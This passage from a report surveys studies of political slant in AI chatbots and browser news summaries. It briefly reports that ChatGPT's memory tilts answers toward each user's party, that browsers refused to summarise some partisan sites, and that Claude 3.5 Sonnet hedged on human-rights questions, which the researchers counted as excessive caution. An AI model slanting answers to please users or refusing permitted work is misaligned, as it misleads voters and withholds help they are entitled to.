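Some sources are partisan and hide it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Its analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

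ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. With only about 24 answers per chatbot, smaller differences, such as the one between Claude (50%) and Gemini (41.7%), could easily be chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period, so this gap may reflect how much each side published rather than a bias in the chatbots.

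The 48.2% is probably higher than the share of all election answers that rely on such sites, because NewsGuard built its prompts around the twelve sites. Another reason for caution is that NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits if people worry about chatbots' sources.

But other journalists have found the same problem. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT drew on such sites in its answers about key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes Washington Post tests involving the Ballot Brief, a site one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's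 Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round of tests it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief. Every sentence an assistant takes from such a site could be true, and the answer could still be slanted by what the site's owner chose to publish, which a link with a neutral-sounding name doesn't reveal.

### Answers that lean toward the user

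Newspapers tend to share their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that differences in readers' political attitudes explained about 20% of the variation in measured slant, while ownership explained about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A newspaper prints one edition for a whole city, but an assistant that remembers past conversations can adjust its slant to each person.

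The Algorithms+Elections Project tested whether ChatGPT does this. Each of its 160 participants asked every question four times in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Repeating the question matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so one answer with memory and one without could differ by chance. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They were not told which answers had used memory.

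Turning memory on changed the slant by only about 0.1 points more than asking again did. On average, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is also less than a tenth of a point. There is strong evidence that memory changes the slant but weaker evidence for the direction of the change, and the researchers call all of these results preliminary. The AI judges may have political leanings, but a constant leaning would affect answers with and without memory equally, so it would mostly cancel out.

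Individual answers sometimes differed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Such recommendations were very rare. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

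A shift of a tenth of a point is unlikely to change many votes, but this kind of slant is harder to catch than a newspaper's. Anyone can buy the Washington Times and check what it left out, but Eastbrook's supporters and opponents of the cut never see the answers the assistant gives the other side.

### Is neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no assistant can be fully neutral. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a political position too. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger, and neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with political views wrote the training text and rated the model's answers, and because a model that is balanced on average can still lean in a particular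 answer.

They don't conclude that developers should give up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a cost:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | Users get frustrated, and a fact such as the current budget can look like an endorsement |
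| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and weak views can gain undeserved credibility |
| Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels the bias | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to what a user needs, and individual answers may still be biased |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce what users already believe |
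| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among assistants with different biases | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

A side-by-side answer is a form of reasonable pluralism, usually with only two views. Some of the other approximations of neutrality contradict one another. For example, ChatGPT's small shift toward the user's party fails uniform neutrality, but a developer who wanted reflective neutrality would consider it a modest success. A company's promise of "neutrality" is therefore vague unless the company says which kind it means.

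The argument that no account can be perfectly neutral is sound, but its practical importance is limited. Both accounts at the start of this section are more slanted than the neutral summary of Eastbrook, and a reader can see that without knowing what a perfectly neutral account would look like. The argument also matters less for factual disputes. As Nyhan puts it, "The center has no monopoly on truth", so an assistant should aim for accuracy rather than a midpoint between the parties.

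### The middle is also a position

Aiming for the middle in a value dispute does not necessarily make an answer neutral. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can mean in practice in a study of Sweden's 2026 election. Six models wrote Swedish texts such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts. Combining 107 political proposals, 77 writing tasks and three wordings (neutral, favourable and unfavourable) produced 148,302 texts across the six models. Another AI model labelled each text by how far it supported the proposal. The researchers averaged these labels into a position from −2 to +2 for each proposal, then compared the results for the neutral wording with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

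None of the six models was clearly aligned with any party. The centre-left Social Democrats were nominally the closest to all six, but the differences were not statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma describes the models as often landing near the centre of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception on migration, crime and gender, where it was more conservative than the others. In Miyazaki and Thompson's tracing of election answers, Grok also relied more than any other model on the New York Times, which Groseclose and Milyo had placed well to the left. The Swedish study and Miyazaki and Thompson's set different tasks, but a count of the sources Grok used most would have been a poor guide to what it wrote in the Swedish study.

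A model can be centrist on average and still take firm positions on single issues. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83. The Left, Green and Centre parties strongly agreed with the proposal, but the other five parties, including the Social Democrats, opposed it. A voter who asked about this issue would have got texts that leaned toward one side, even from a model that was centrist overall.

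Some of the apparent moderation may also come from the prompts. The neutral prompt on the euro was for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which suggests an argument in favour. The same five models that supported a third legal gender also averaged +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, a conservative demand. A model that argues for whatever the prompt proposes will look centrist if the list contains enough proposals from both sides. Bruinsma and colleagues also published their results before people had finished checking the AI-assigned labels.

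Even if the models really are centrist, they are centrist by Swedish standards. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar test in the United States found all models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and they suggest this is partly because Swedish politics is further left. The same text about taxes could therefore be centrist in Stockholm and left-wing in Texas. Within Sweden, voters for the Left Party and for the nationalist Sweden Democrats could both fairly say that a centrist text is slanted against them.

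### Who decides which sides exist?

Before an assistant can balance the sides of an issue, someone has to choose which sides to include. In the Swedish study, the makers of three online voting guides chose 97 of the 107 proposals and decided where each party stood, using manifestos, expert opinion and the parties' own answers. Bruinsma and colleagues added the other ten proposals. The comparison left out parties without seats in parliament and voters who wanted an answer other than "agree" or "disagree". Both American measures of newspaper slant similarly cover only the range of opinion in Congress.

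The philosopher John Rawls's idea of "reasonable" views may be of limited help to assistants because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, he deliberately left the term vague. When they tested several older models, they had to make such choices themselves, and they decided that questions about universal human rights needed a direct answer without balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives on 68.8% of those questions. The researchers counted that as excessive caution, but someone who disputes one of the rights might have called it fair.

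Each possible authority has a limitation. Elected parties leave out minorities without seats, and opinion polls leave out any option the pollster didn't offer. Experts can say which factual claims are credible but have no special authority over what a city should value. Maximum equal approval, a standard that favours the answer both sides approve of most equally, still requires someone to define the two sides.

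The assistant often chooses which views to include itself, based on its training and search results. That gives an advantage to groups that publish a lot. Suppose Eastbrook's police union and the charity that runs the crisis teams both have busy websites. A search will find them easily, and the answer will present two sides. A resident who wants both the patrols and the crisis teams has no website, so that view will probably not appear unless the assistant looks for a third.

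## How well does a single neutral summary work?

Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet can all summarise the news article a reader has open. These are the easiest neutral summaries to test, because anyone can compare them with the article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of all three browsers on political articles sampled from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A script opened each page and asked the browser for its standard summary. All three browsers returned usable summaries of 13,777 articles, 41,331 summaries in total.

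### Are the summaries accurate?

An AI model split each summary into sentences and checked them against the article. In the average summary, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Human checkers labelled 880 of the sentences, and the model agreed with them 94% of the time. Edge's summaries were the most accurate (88.3%) and Chrome's the least (76.6%), but no browser's summaries were significantly more accurate for one political side's outlets than for the other's.

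About one sentence in six therefore failed the test. Of the 163 sentences that failed in the hand-checked sample, 39 were harmless. They added correct background, used text from elsewhere on the page or, in one case, corrected the article's mistake about a book title. Most of the others distorted something in the article. The most common fault was misattribution. For example, one summary credited each of two people with the other's statement as well as their own. Another summary said Donald Trump had not tried to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, when the article said he had made few attempts.

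Small distortions like these matter more in contested news, where the dispute is often about who said what and how strongly. If only Eastbrook's police chief blamed the budget cut for the burglaries, a summary that says the mayor did too wrongly puts the mayor on one side of a political dispute.

Only 1% of the sentences were outright inventions. But the nine invented claims appeared in nine different summaries out of 90, so a reader might find one in every ten summaries. The sample is too small to estimate that rate precisely.

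### Which slants did the browsers remove?

Xia and colleagues also had a model rate the slant of each article and summary from its framing, tone and evaluative language. Of the slanted articles, 30.8% received a more neutral summary, while 94.7% of neutral articles received a neutral one. The browsers rarely added slant but usually left it in place. Keeping the slant is sometimes correct, because a summary that removed the opinion from an opinion column would misreport it.

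The browsers did not treat the two parties alike. This table shows how often each kind of article received a more neutral summary:

| Kind of article | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
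| Hostile to Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |

All three browsers toned down hostility to Democrats more often than hostility to Republicans. After reading 20 articles and their summaries, Xia and colleagues suggested that this gap comes at least partly from the articles. Those hostile to Republicans tended to be critical from start to finish, so there was little else to summarise. Criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans, which a summary can easily omit. This explanation fits the full data, in which 27% of the anti-Democratic articles also favoured Republicans but only 14% of the anti-Republican ones favoured Democrats. Praise was also easier to neutralise than criticism, because it often depended on emphasis and one-sided quotation.

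That explanation is plausible for Chrome and Comet, which toned down praise for the two parties at almost the same rate. It doesn't explain why Edge toned down praise for Republicans so much more than praise for Democrats, or why only Edge treated right-leaning articles differently from left-leaning ones. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic articles. Xia and colleagues concluded that Edge may be biased here, though their audit couldn't show whether the cause was the model, its instructions or something else.

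The results also differed by topic. On immigration, the browsers made 36% of right-leaning articles more neutral but only 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, the figures were 33% for right-leaning articles and 45% for left-leaning ones. A reader who mainly follows one issue could therefore get consistently slanted news from a browser that looks balanced on average.

The audit also leaves out some of the most partisan sites. Xia and colleagues had to drop Breitbart and ZeroHedge, both on the right, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

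Earlier models seem to have done worse. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) studied 20,344 news articles on five divisive issues and found that several models' summaries tilted towards the Democrats, most of all on gun control. The two studies used different methods, so better models may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Why are open questions harder?

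The Eastbrook resident asks about burglaries without supplying an article, so the assistant has to find sources, choose among them and combine what they report. It can make mistakes at each step.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest test of such answers by journalists. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

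Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Controversy wasn't the only difficulty, since 47% of answers to a plain factual question about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar also had problems. The assistants generally struggled with stories whose facts were changing quickly.

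These figures are probably too pessimistic for today's assistants. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. Most questions told the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have caused some of the cases where Gemini falsely claimed to quote them. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want AI companies to give them more control over their content and more prominent links.

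*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC stories in six languages. Six models averaged 88.1%, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. But people who ask about the news don't supply possible answers, and without the five options, accuracy on one day's questions fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

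Summarising an article is easier because most of the errors came from the search for sources. In 71.5% of the 1,497 errors, the model had found no useful source, or had found one on the same topic with different details. For example, a Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English sources that put the figure at 10–12%. In only 3.3% of the errors had the model misread the right source. A browser with the article already open can skip the search, but its summary can draw only on what one newsroom chose to print.

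The main results of the three audits measure different things:

| Audit | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise an open article | Sentences the article fully supports | 82.8% |
| EBU and BBC | Answer a news question | Answers with a significant problem | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Answer a question about that day's news | Correct answers | 88.1% with options; about 71% without them, on one day |

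The browsers do worse when whole summaries are counted instead of sentences. At least one sentence lacked full support in 58% of Comet's summaries, 75% of Edge's and 88% of Chrome's. Many of those faults were trivial, whereas the journalists' 45% includes only problems they considered significant. Summaries of a given article are probably still more reliable than answers to open questions, but the gap is narrower than it looks from comparing 82.8% with 45%.

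An open question can also contain a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues slipped false details into questions about real events, and the accuracy of four models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The weakest, GPT-5, accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so ordinary users would see fewer failures. Still, a loaded question about contested news, such as "Why did the police cut cause more burglaries?", carries a similar risk.

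Combining sources creates another problem when they disagree. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares how different language editions of Wikipedia describe the same wars and territorial disputes. Models that had to reconcile these accounts tended to choose one side when given ordinary instructions. When explicitly told to preserve the disagreement, they produced summaries that were rated perfectly neutral. A developer who asks only for one coherent account may therefore get one side's account in a neutral tone.

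Results also depend on the product. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. That is worrying because far more people see those summaries than ask a chatbot for news.

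### What do readers see as neutral?

Readers can see a summary as partisan even when it is accurate. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked Americans to judge the slant of the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements, comparing the answers head to head.

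On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The hostile media effect would lead Democrats to see a tilt against their side, so their agreement with Republicans is fairly good evidence that the tilt was real. Participants saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, xAI's as the second most, and Google's as the least. They also saw xAI's models as left-leaning, though the company advertises its lack of bias.

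The three researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that hadn't been given the instruction argued for abolition and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model that had been given it presented strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Participants found the neutral answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived bias particularly among Republicans.

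This is good evidence that a simple instruction helps, but weaker evidence that a single neutral account works, because the death penalty answer people liked included both sides' arguments and so was already partly a side-by-side answer. How people on each side react to a fuller side-by-side answer is a separate question.

Some of the extra trust may also have come from tone, since the neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". These words do little harm in a dispute over values like the one about the death penalty, but on Eastbrook's online form they could make a weak theory sound like an open question. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct.

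Hall also warned that AI could not yet accurately predict how people would perceive an answer. This calls for some caution about the browser audit, which used a model to rate slant. That model was newer than those he had in mind, and it matched a human annotator's rating of ideological slant 80% of the time, but one trained annotator does not represent the range of partisan readers.

### Can an accurate summary change opinions?

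*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read about two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and a 1968 student campaign for courses on the histories of ethnic minorities. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read Wikipedia's text or one of three kinds of summary by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model: its default version, one with a liberal framing or one with a conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. The researchers then asked participants for their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

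People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and those who read the default summaries averaged 3.57. The average was 3.67 with the liberal framing and 3.36 with the conservative one. GPT-4o's default summaries moved opinion about half as far from the Wikipedia result as its deliberately liberal ones did, even though they contained no false statements and nobody had asked for a slant.

The effect was small, at 0.14 standard deviations, and the evidence for it isn't very strong. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical check moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect within them. The baseline was Wikipedia's text, which has its own emphasis, so the experiment shows that the two accounts influenced readers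 differently, but not which account was closer to neutral.

The researchers also chose events that few people know well. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said they would probably have found no effect with the attacks of 11 September 2001, because people already hold firm views about them. A news story that has just broken may be more like the Seattle strike. A resident who has argued about Eastbrook's police cut for a year is less likely to be swayed by a summary than someone who has never heard of Eastbrook and has little to check the summary against. Karell also suggested that small shifts might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but the experiment didn't test that.

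### What the reader cannot see

The main weakness of a neutral summary is that readers cannot see what it left out. Participants in the Yale experiment could have checked every sentence of the GPT-4o text and found nothing wrong.

Most accuracy tests also miss omissions. Suppose a newspaper reports that burglaries rose by 12% in Eastbrook and 9% in neighbouring cities, and a summary keeps only the first figure. The article supports every sentence of the summary, so the summary would score 100% in the browser audit. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study did look for missing context and found serious gaps in 14% of answers. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on the Kremlin and a Russian embassy and didn't mention the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office.

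Even a summary that reports an article's conclusion correctly can leave out the reasons for it. Xia and colleagues describe an article about "DOGE dividend" cheques, a promised payment to Americans. The article contained 20 paragraphs of background, calculations and quotations from both sides. The browsers' summaries opened by stating that the payments would almost certainly not happen, which gave readers less chance to judge that conclusion for themselves.

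A summary's calm tone can make its omissions harder to notice. The browsers reduced the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, which many readers will welcome. But readers can tell from a column's anger that it presents one side's case, and they may miss this in a polite summary of the same column. A side-by-side answer can omit just as much, but it at least shows readers that another case exists.

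Defenders of the neutral summary can reply that it is short and readable. The evidence on readability is strong. The summaries were clearer than the originals for 80.3% of unclear articles, and the browsers removed the clickbait from 86.6% of the few articles that used it. However, 78% of the most engaging articles received less engaging summaries. Any short account, including the newspaper article itself, leaves something out, and someone who would otherwise have read only the headline may learn more from a summary.

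A single neutral summary works well for settled facts. The Eastbrook resident loses almost nothing by learning in one sentence that the police budget fell by 8%. It works less well when it leaves out the reason people disagree. The assistant can partly fix this by ending with a sentence such as "This leaves out the debate over whether the crisis teams are worth the money." That adds only a few words and gives the resident a question to ask next.

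## Do people on both sides accept an answer that gives both sides?

In a large American experiment, people on both sides rated answers that give both sides moderately well. They could have rejected them, since partisans often see even fair coverage as biased against them. In a side-by-side answer about Eastbrook, for example, supporters of the police cut have to read that it helped burglars, and opponents have to read that burglary was rising anyway.

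In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues had 7,434 people rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. One issue was whether to move some police funding to social services, which is almost exactly what Eastbrook did.

### What is maximum equal approval?

The experiment tested a standard of neutrality called maximum equal approval. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), an answer meets this standard when as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side approves.

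Both conditions are necessary. If equality were enough, an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as neutral. If approval were enough, an assistant could please the larger side and ignore the smaller one.

To state this precisely, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval scores, from 0 to 1, that the two sides give an answer y. The answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. If P is the set of answers on the frontier, the maximum equal approval answer is

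y* = the answer y in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

In theory, exactly one point on the frontier gets equal approval from both sides, because moving along the frontier always raises one side's approval and lowers the other's. But researchers can compare only the answers they have tested.

The standard doesn't require anyone to locate the political centre, which was the weak point of the think-tank measure of newspaper slant.

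### How did the experiment work?

For each issue, the researchers divided participants by their answer to one question, which was similar to those in established surveys. A conservative who approved of labour unions therefore counted as liberal on that issue. This was sensible, since most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

Almost all of the 200 prompts were lightly edited Reddit posts. Some were neutral ("What is your opinion on social workers replacing the police?") and others were loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Each prompt got eight answers of about 150 words, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one balanced.

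To write the short balanced answer, GPT-5.4 condensed its two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, then added an opening that acknowledged several perspectives and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

Participants read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated seven statements about each answer or the AI that wrote it, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

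### Which answers did both sides approve of?

This table gives the average approval scores over all 20 issues. The last two columns apply the definition to those averages:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | No |
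| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 | No |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| Conservative case only (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Liberal case only (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |

Grok's default answers were as even as the balanced ones, with a gap of 0.01 between the two sides' scores. But the balanced answers scored 0.08 higher with both sides, so Grok's answers are not on the frontier despite the small gap.

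Grok's evenness is also partly a result of averaging over 20 issues, which cancels out its leans on individual ones. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy.

Stray and colleagues applied the formula to each issue separately. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues (60%), the default answers from GPT and Gemini won on three each, and Claude's won on two. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 issues, and Grok's default answer was on it for one. Measuring the gap as a ratio, or choosing the answer whose lower score was highest, also gave the balanced answer 60% of the wins.

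GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, so the fairest comparison is with its default answers. Giving both sides raised approval among conservatives from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered it among liberals from 0.72 to 0.69. That is a good trade for a company that wants both groups to trust its assistant. However, the researchers gave the model the two sides, which an ordinary assistant would have to identify itself.

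### How much approval does balance cost?

People slightly preferred answers that argued only for their own side. When they were given the balanced answer instead, approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, a loss of about 8% for each group. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by only 2% at most.

The 8% understates the drop, though, because the average scores covered only a small part of the scale. Even an answer that argued only for the other side averaged 0.47 or 0.48, just below "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5). That was only 0.27 lower than an answer that argued for the reader's own side. A balanced answer scored 0.06 lower than the own-side answer, which is 22% of that difference.

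The scores are average ratings, so they don't mean that 68% or 69% of people approved. "Agree" counts as 0.75, so the average rating of a balanced answer fell between indifference and mild approval.

On a few issues, giving both sides lowered approval much more. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on police funding. The researchers attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side's case. That is plausible, especially for abortion, because someone who believes that abortion is killing is unlikely to welcome a paragraph in favour of it. But part of the drop may have come from a weak case for one side, even when both sides got paragraphs of equal length. If an assistant gives both sides in Eastbrook, supporters of the cut will probably object more than these averages suggest.

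Each person in the experiment saw only one answer per issue, so nobody chose between a balanced answer and a one-sided one. A small loss of approval might matter more when people can switch to an assistant that agrees with them. Participants who approved of an answer tended to say they would use the AI again, but saying so after reading 150 words is weak evidence that they would. They also read strangers' questions, and might have cared more about their own.

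In the earlier study of slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, telling models to be neutral made Republicans only "modestly" more interested in using them, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

### What did readers complain about?

Participants also explained in their own words what they liked and disliked. They strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. An AI model then sorted their comments by the reasons given.

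Some readers objected that there weren't two sides. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." This complaint appeared in 10% of the comments on strongly disliked balanced answers and 6% of those on disliked default answers. The complaints about balanced answers amount to only about 0.4% of all the balanced answers people read. But the issues in the experiment were disputes about values, where presenting two sides is usually appropriate. The complaint would probably be more common, and more often justified, for a factual dispute such as the one about Eastbrook's online form.

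A more common complaint about the disliked balanced answers, made in 45% of the comments, was that they were one-sided. These answers gave each side a paragraph of equal length, so this looks like the hostile media effect again. Another 20% of the comments called the answer unclear or incoherent, twice the share for default answers.

Among comments on answers that people liked, 66% of those about balanced answers praised them for presenting both sides, compared with 29% of those about default answers. Readers also praised the balanced answers more often for being impartial even when they disagreed with the reader (40% against 19%), but less often for accuracy (13% against 24%) and for citing evidence (3% against 10%). A 150-word answer has little room for evidence once it includes two arguments, an opening and an ending.

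Loaded questions lowered approval, especially of default answers. They may also lead to narrower answers, since *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. A resident who asks "Why did the council let burglars run wild?" probably needs to hear the other side more than one who asks a neutral question, but may hear less of it.

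### What if there are more than two sides?

The Eastbrook resident who wants both the patrols and the crisis teams could approve of a two-sided answer even if it left out their own view. A different measure, the OvertonScore, is higher when an answer includes that view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as reasonable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes that a model could give all the reasonable answers instead of picking one.

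Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how close models come to that. For one question,

coverage = viewpoints the answer represents ÷ all viewpoints in the window,

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

The researchers identified the viewpoints by surveying 1,208 Americans. Each person answered three of 60 questions about politics, family, work and other subjects. They wrote their own view, voted on what others had written, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike. A group's viewpoint counted as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 on average.

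The algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: that gun laws should be stricter (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%). Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it raises the score to 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

The models averaged 0.39 over all 60 questions. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. Newer models do not seem clearly better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used an AI judge to predict people's ratings on the political questions, and estimated scores of 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The older models scored between 0.22 and 0.36 on the same questions when people rated them.

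A low score doesn't always mean the model answered badly. The algorithm found 17 viewpoints on defunding the police, for example. Only about 60 people answered each question, or three or four per viewpoint, so some of the 17 are probably chance differences in voting. Even if all 17 were real, no answer short enough for a busy person to read could represent them all fairly.

Stray and colleagues point out that adding a perspective always improves the OvertonScore, but can reduce maximum equal approval if the addition annoys other readers or makes the answer too long. Of the two measures, the OvertonScore suits someone who worries about leaving minorities out, while maximum equal approval suits someone who wants people to keep using the same source.

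Including more views may also make a model look less neutral. Among the seven models that appeared in both studies, those with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted to people in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study (a correlation of −0.41 between OvertonScore and perceived neutrality). With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but it is plausible because a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral to both parties and still leave many people feeling unrepresented.

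A model could also raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of an answer's views that people hold or consider defensible. If an answer lists ten views on gun control, including all six that people hold, its coverage is 6/6 but its validity is 6/10.

Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which views to include by how many people hold them. If an answer has room for k views, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have its view represented. With room for three views, the Eastbrook residents who want both services would be guaranteed a place if they made up at least a third of the city. This is fairer than relying on who has the busiest website, but it gives no weight to evidence.

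### Do people who distrust mainstream news accept balance?

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) expected people who believe in conspiracy theories to distrust a chatbot that gave both sides. The researchers built one called Infobot, which offered eight headlines about climate change, four from mainstream coverage and four from "alternative" coverage. In the first study, the alternative coverage included two articles alleging a secret agenda. Users picked at least four headlines and read short summaries of the articles.

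The first study compared people with strong and weak belief in conspiracy theories in general. The two groups turned out to agree about equally that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers much. The second study therefore compared people with strong and weak belief in conspiracy theories about the climate. Both groups rated Infobot on scales from 1 to 7:

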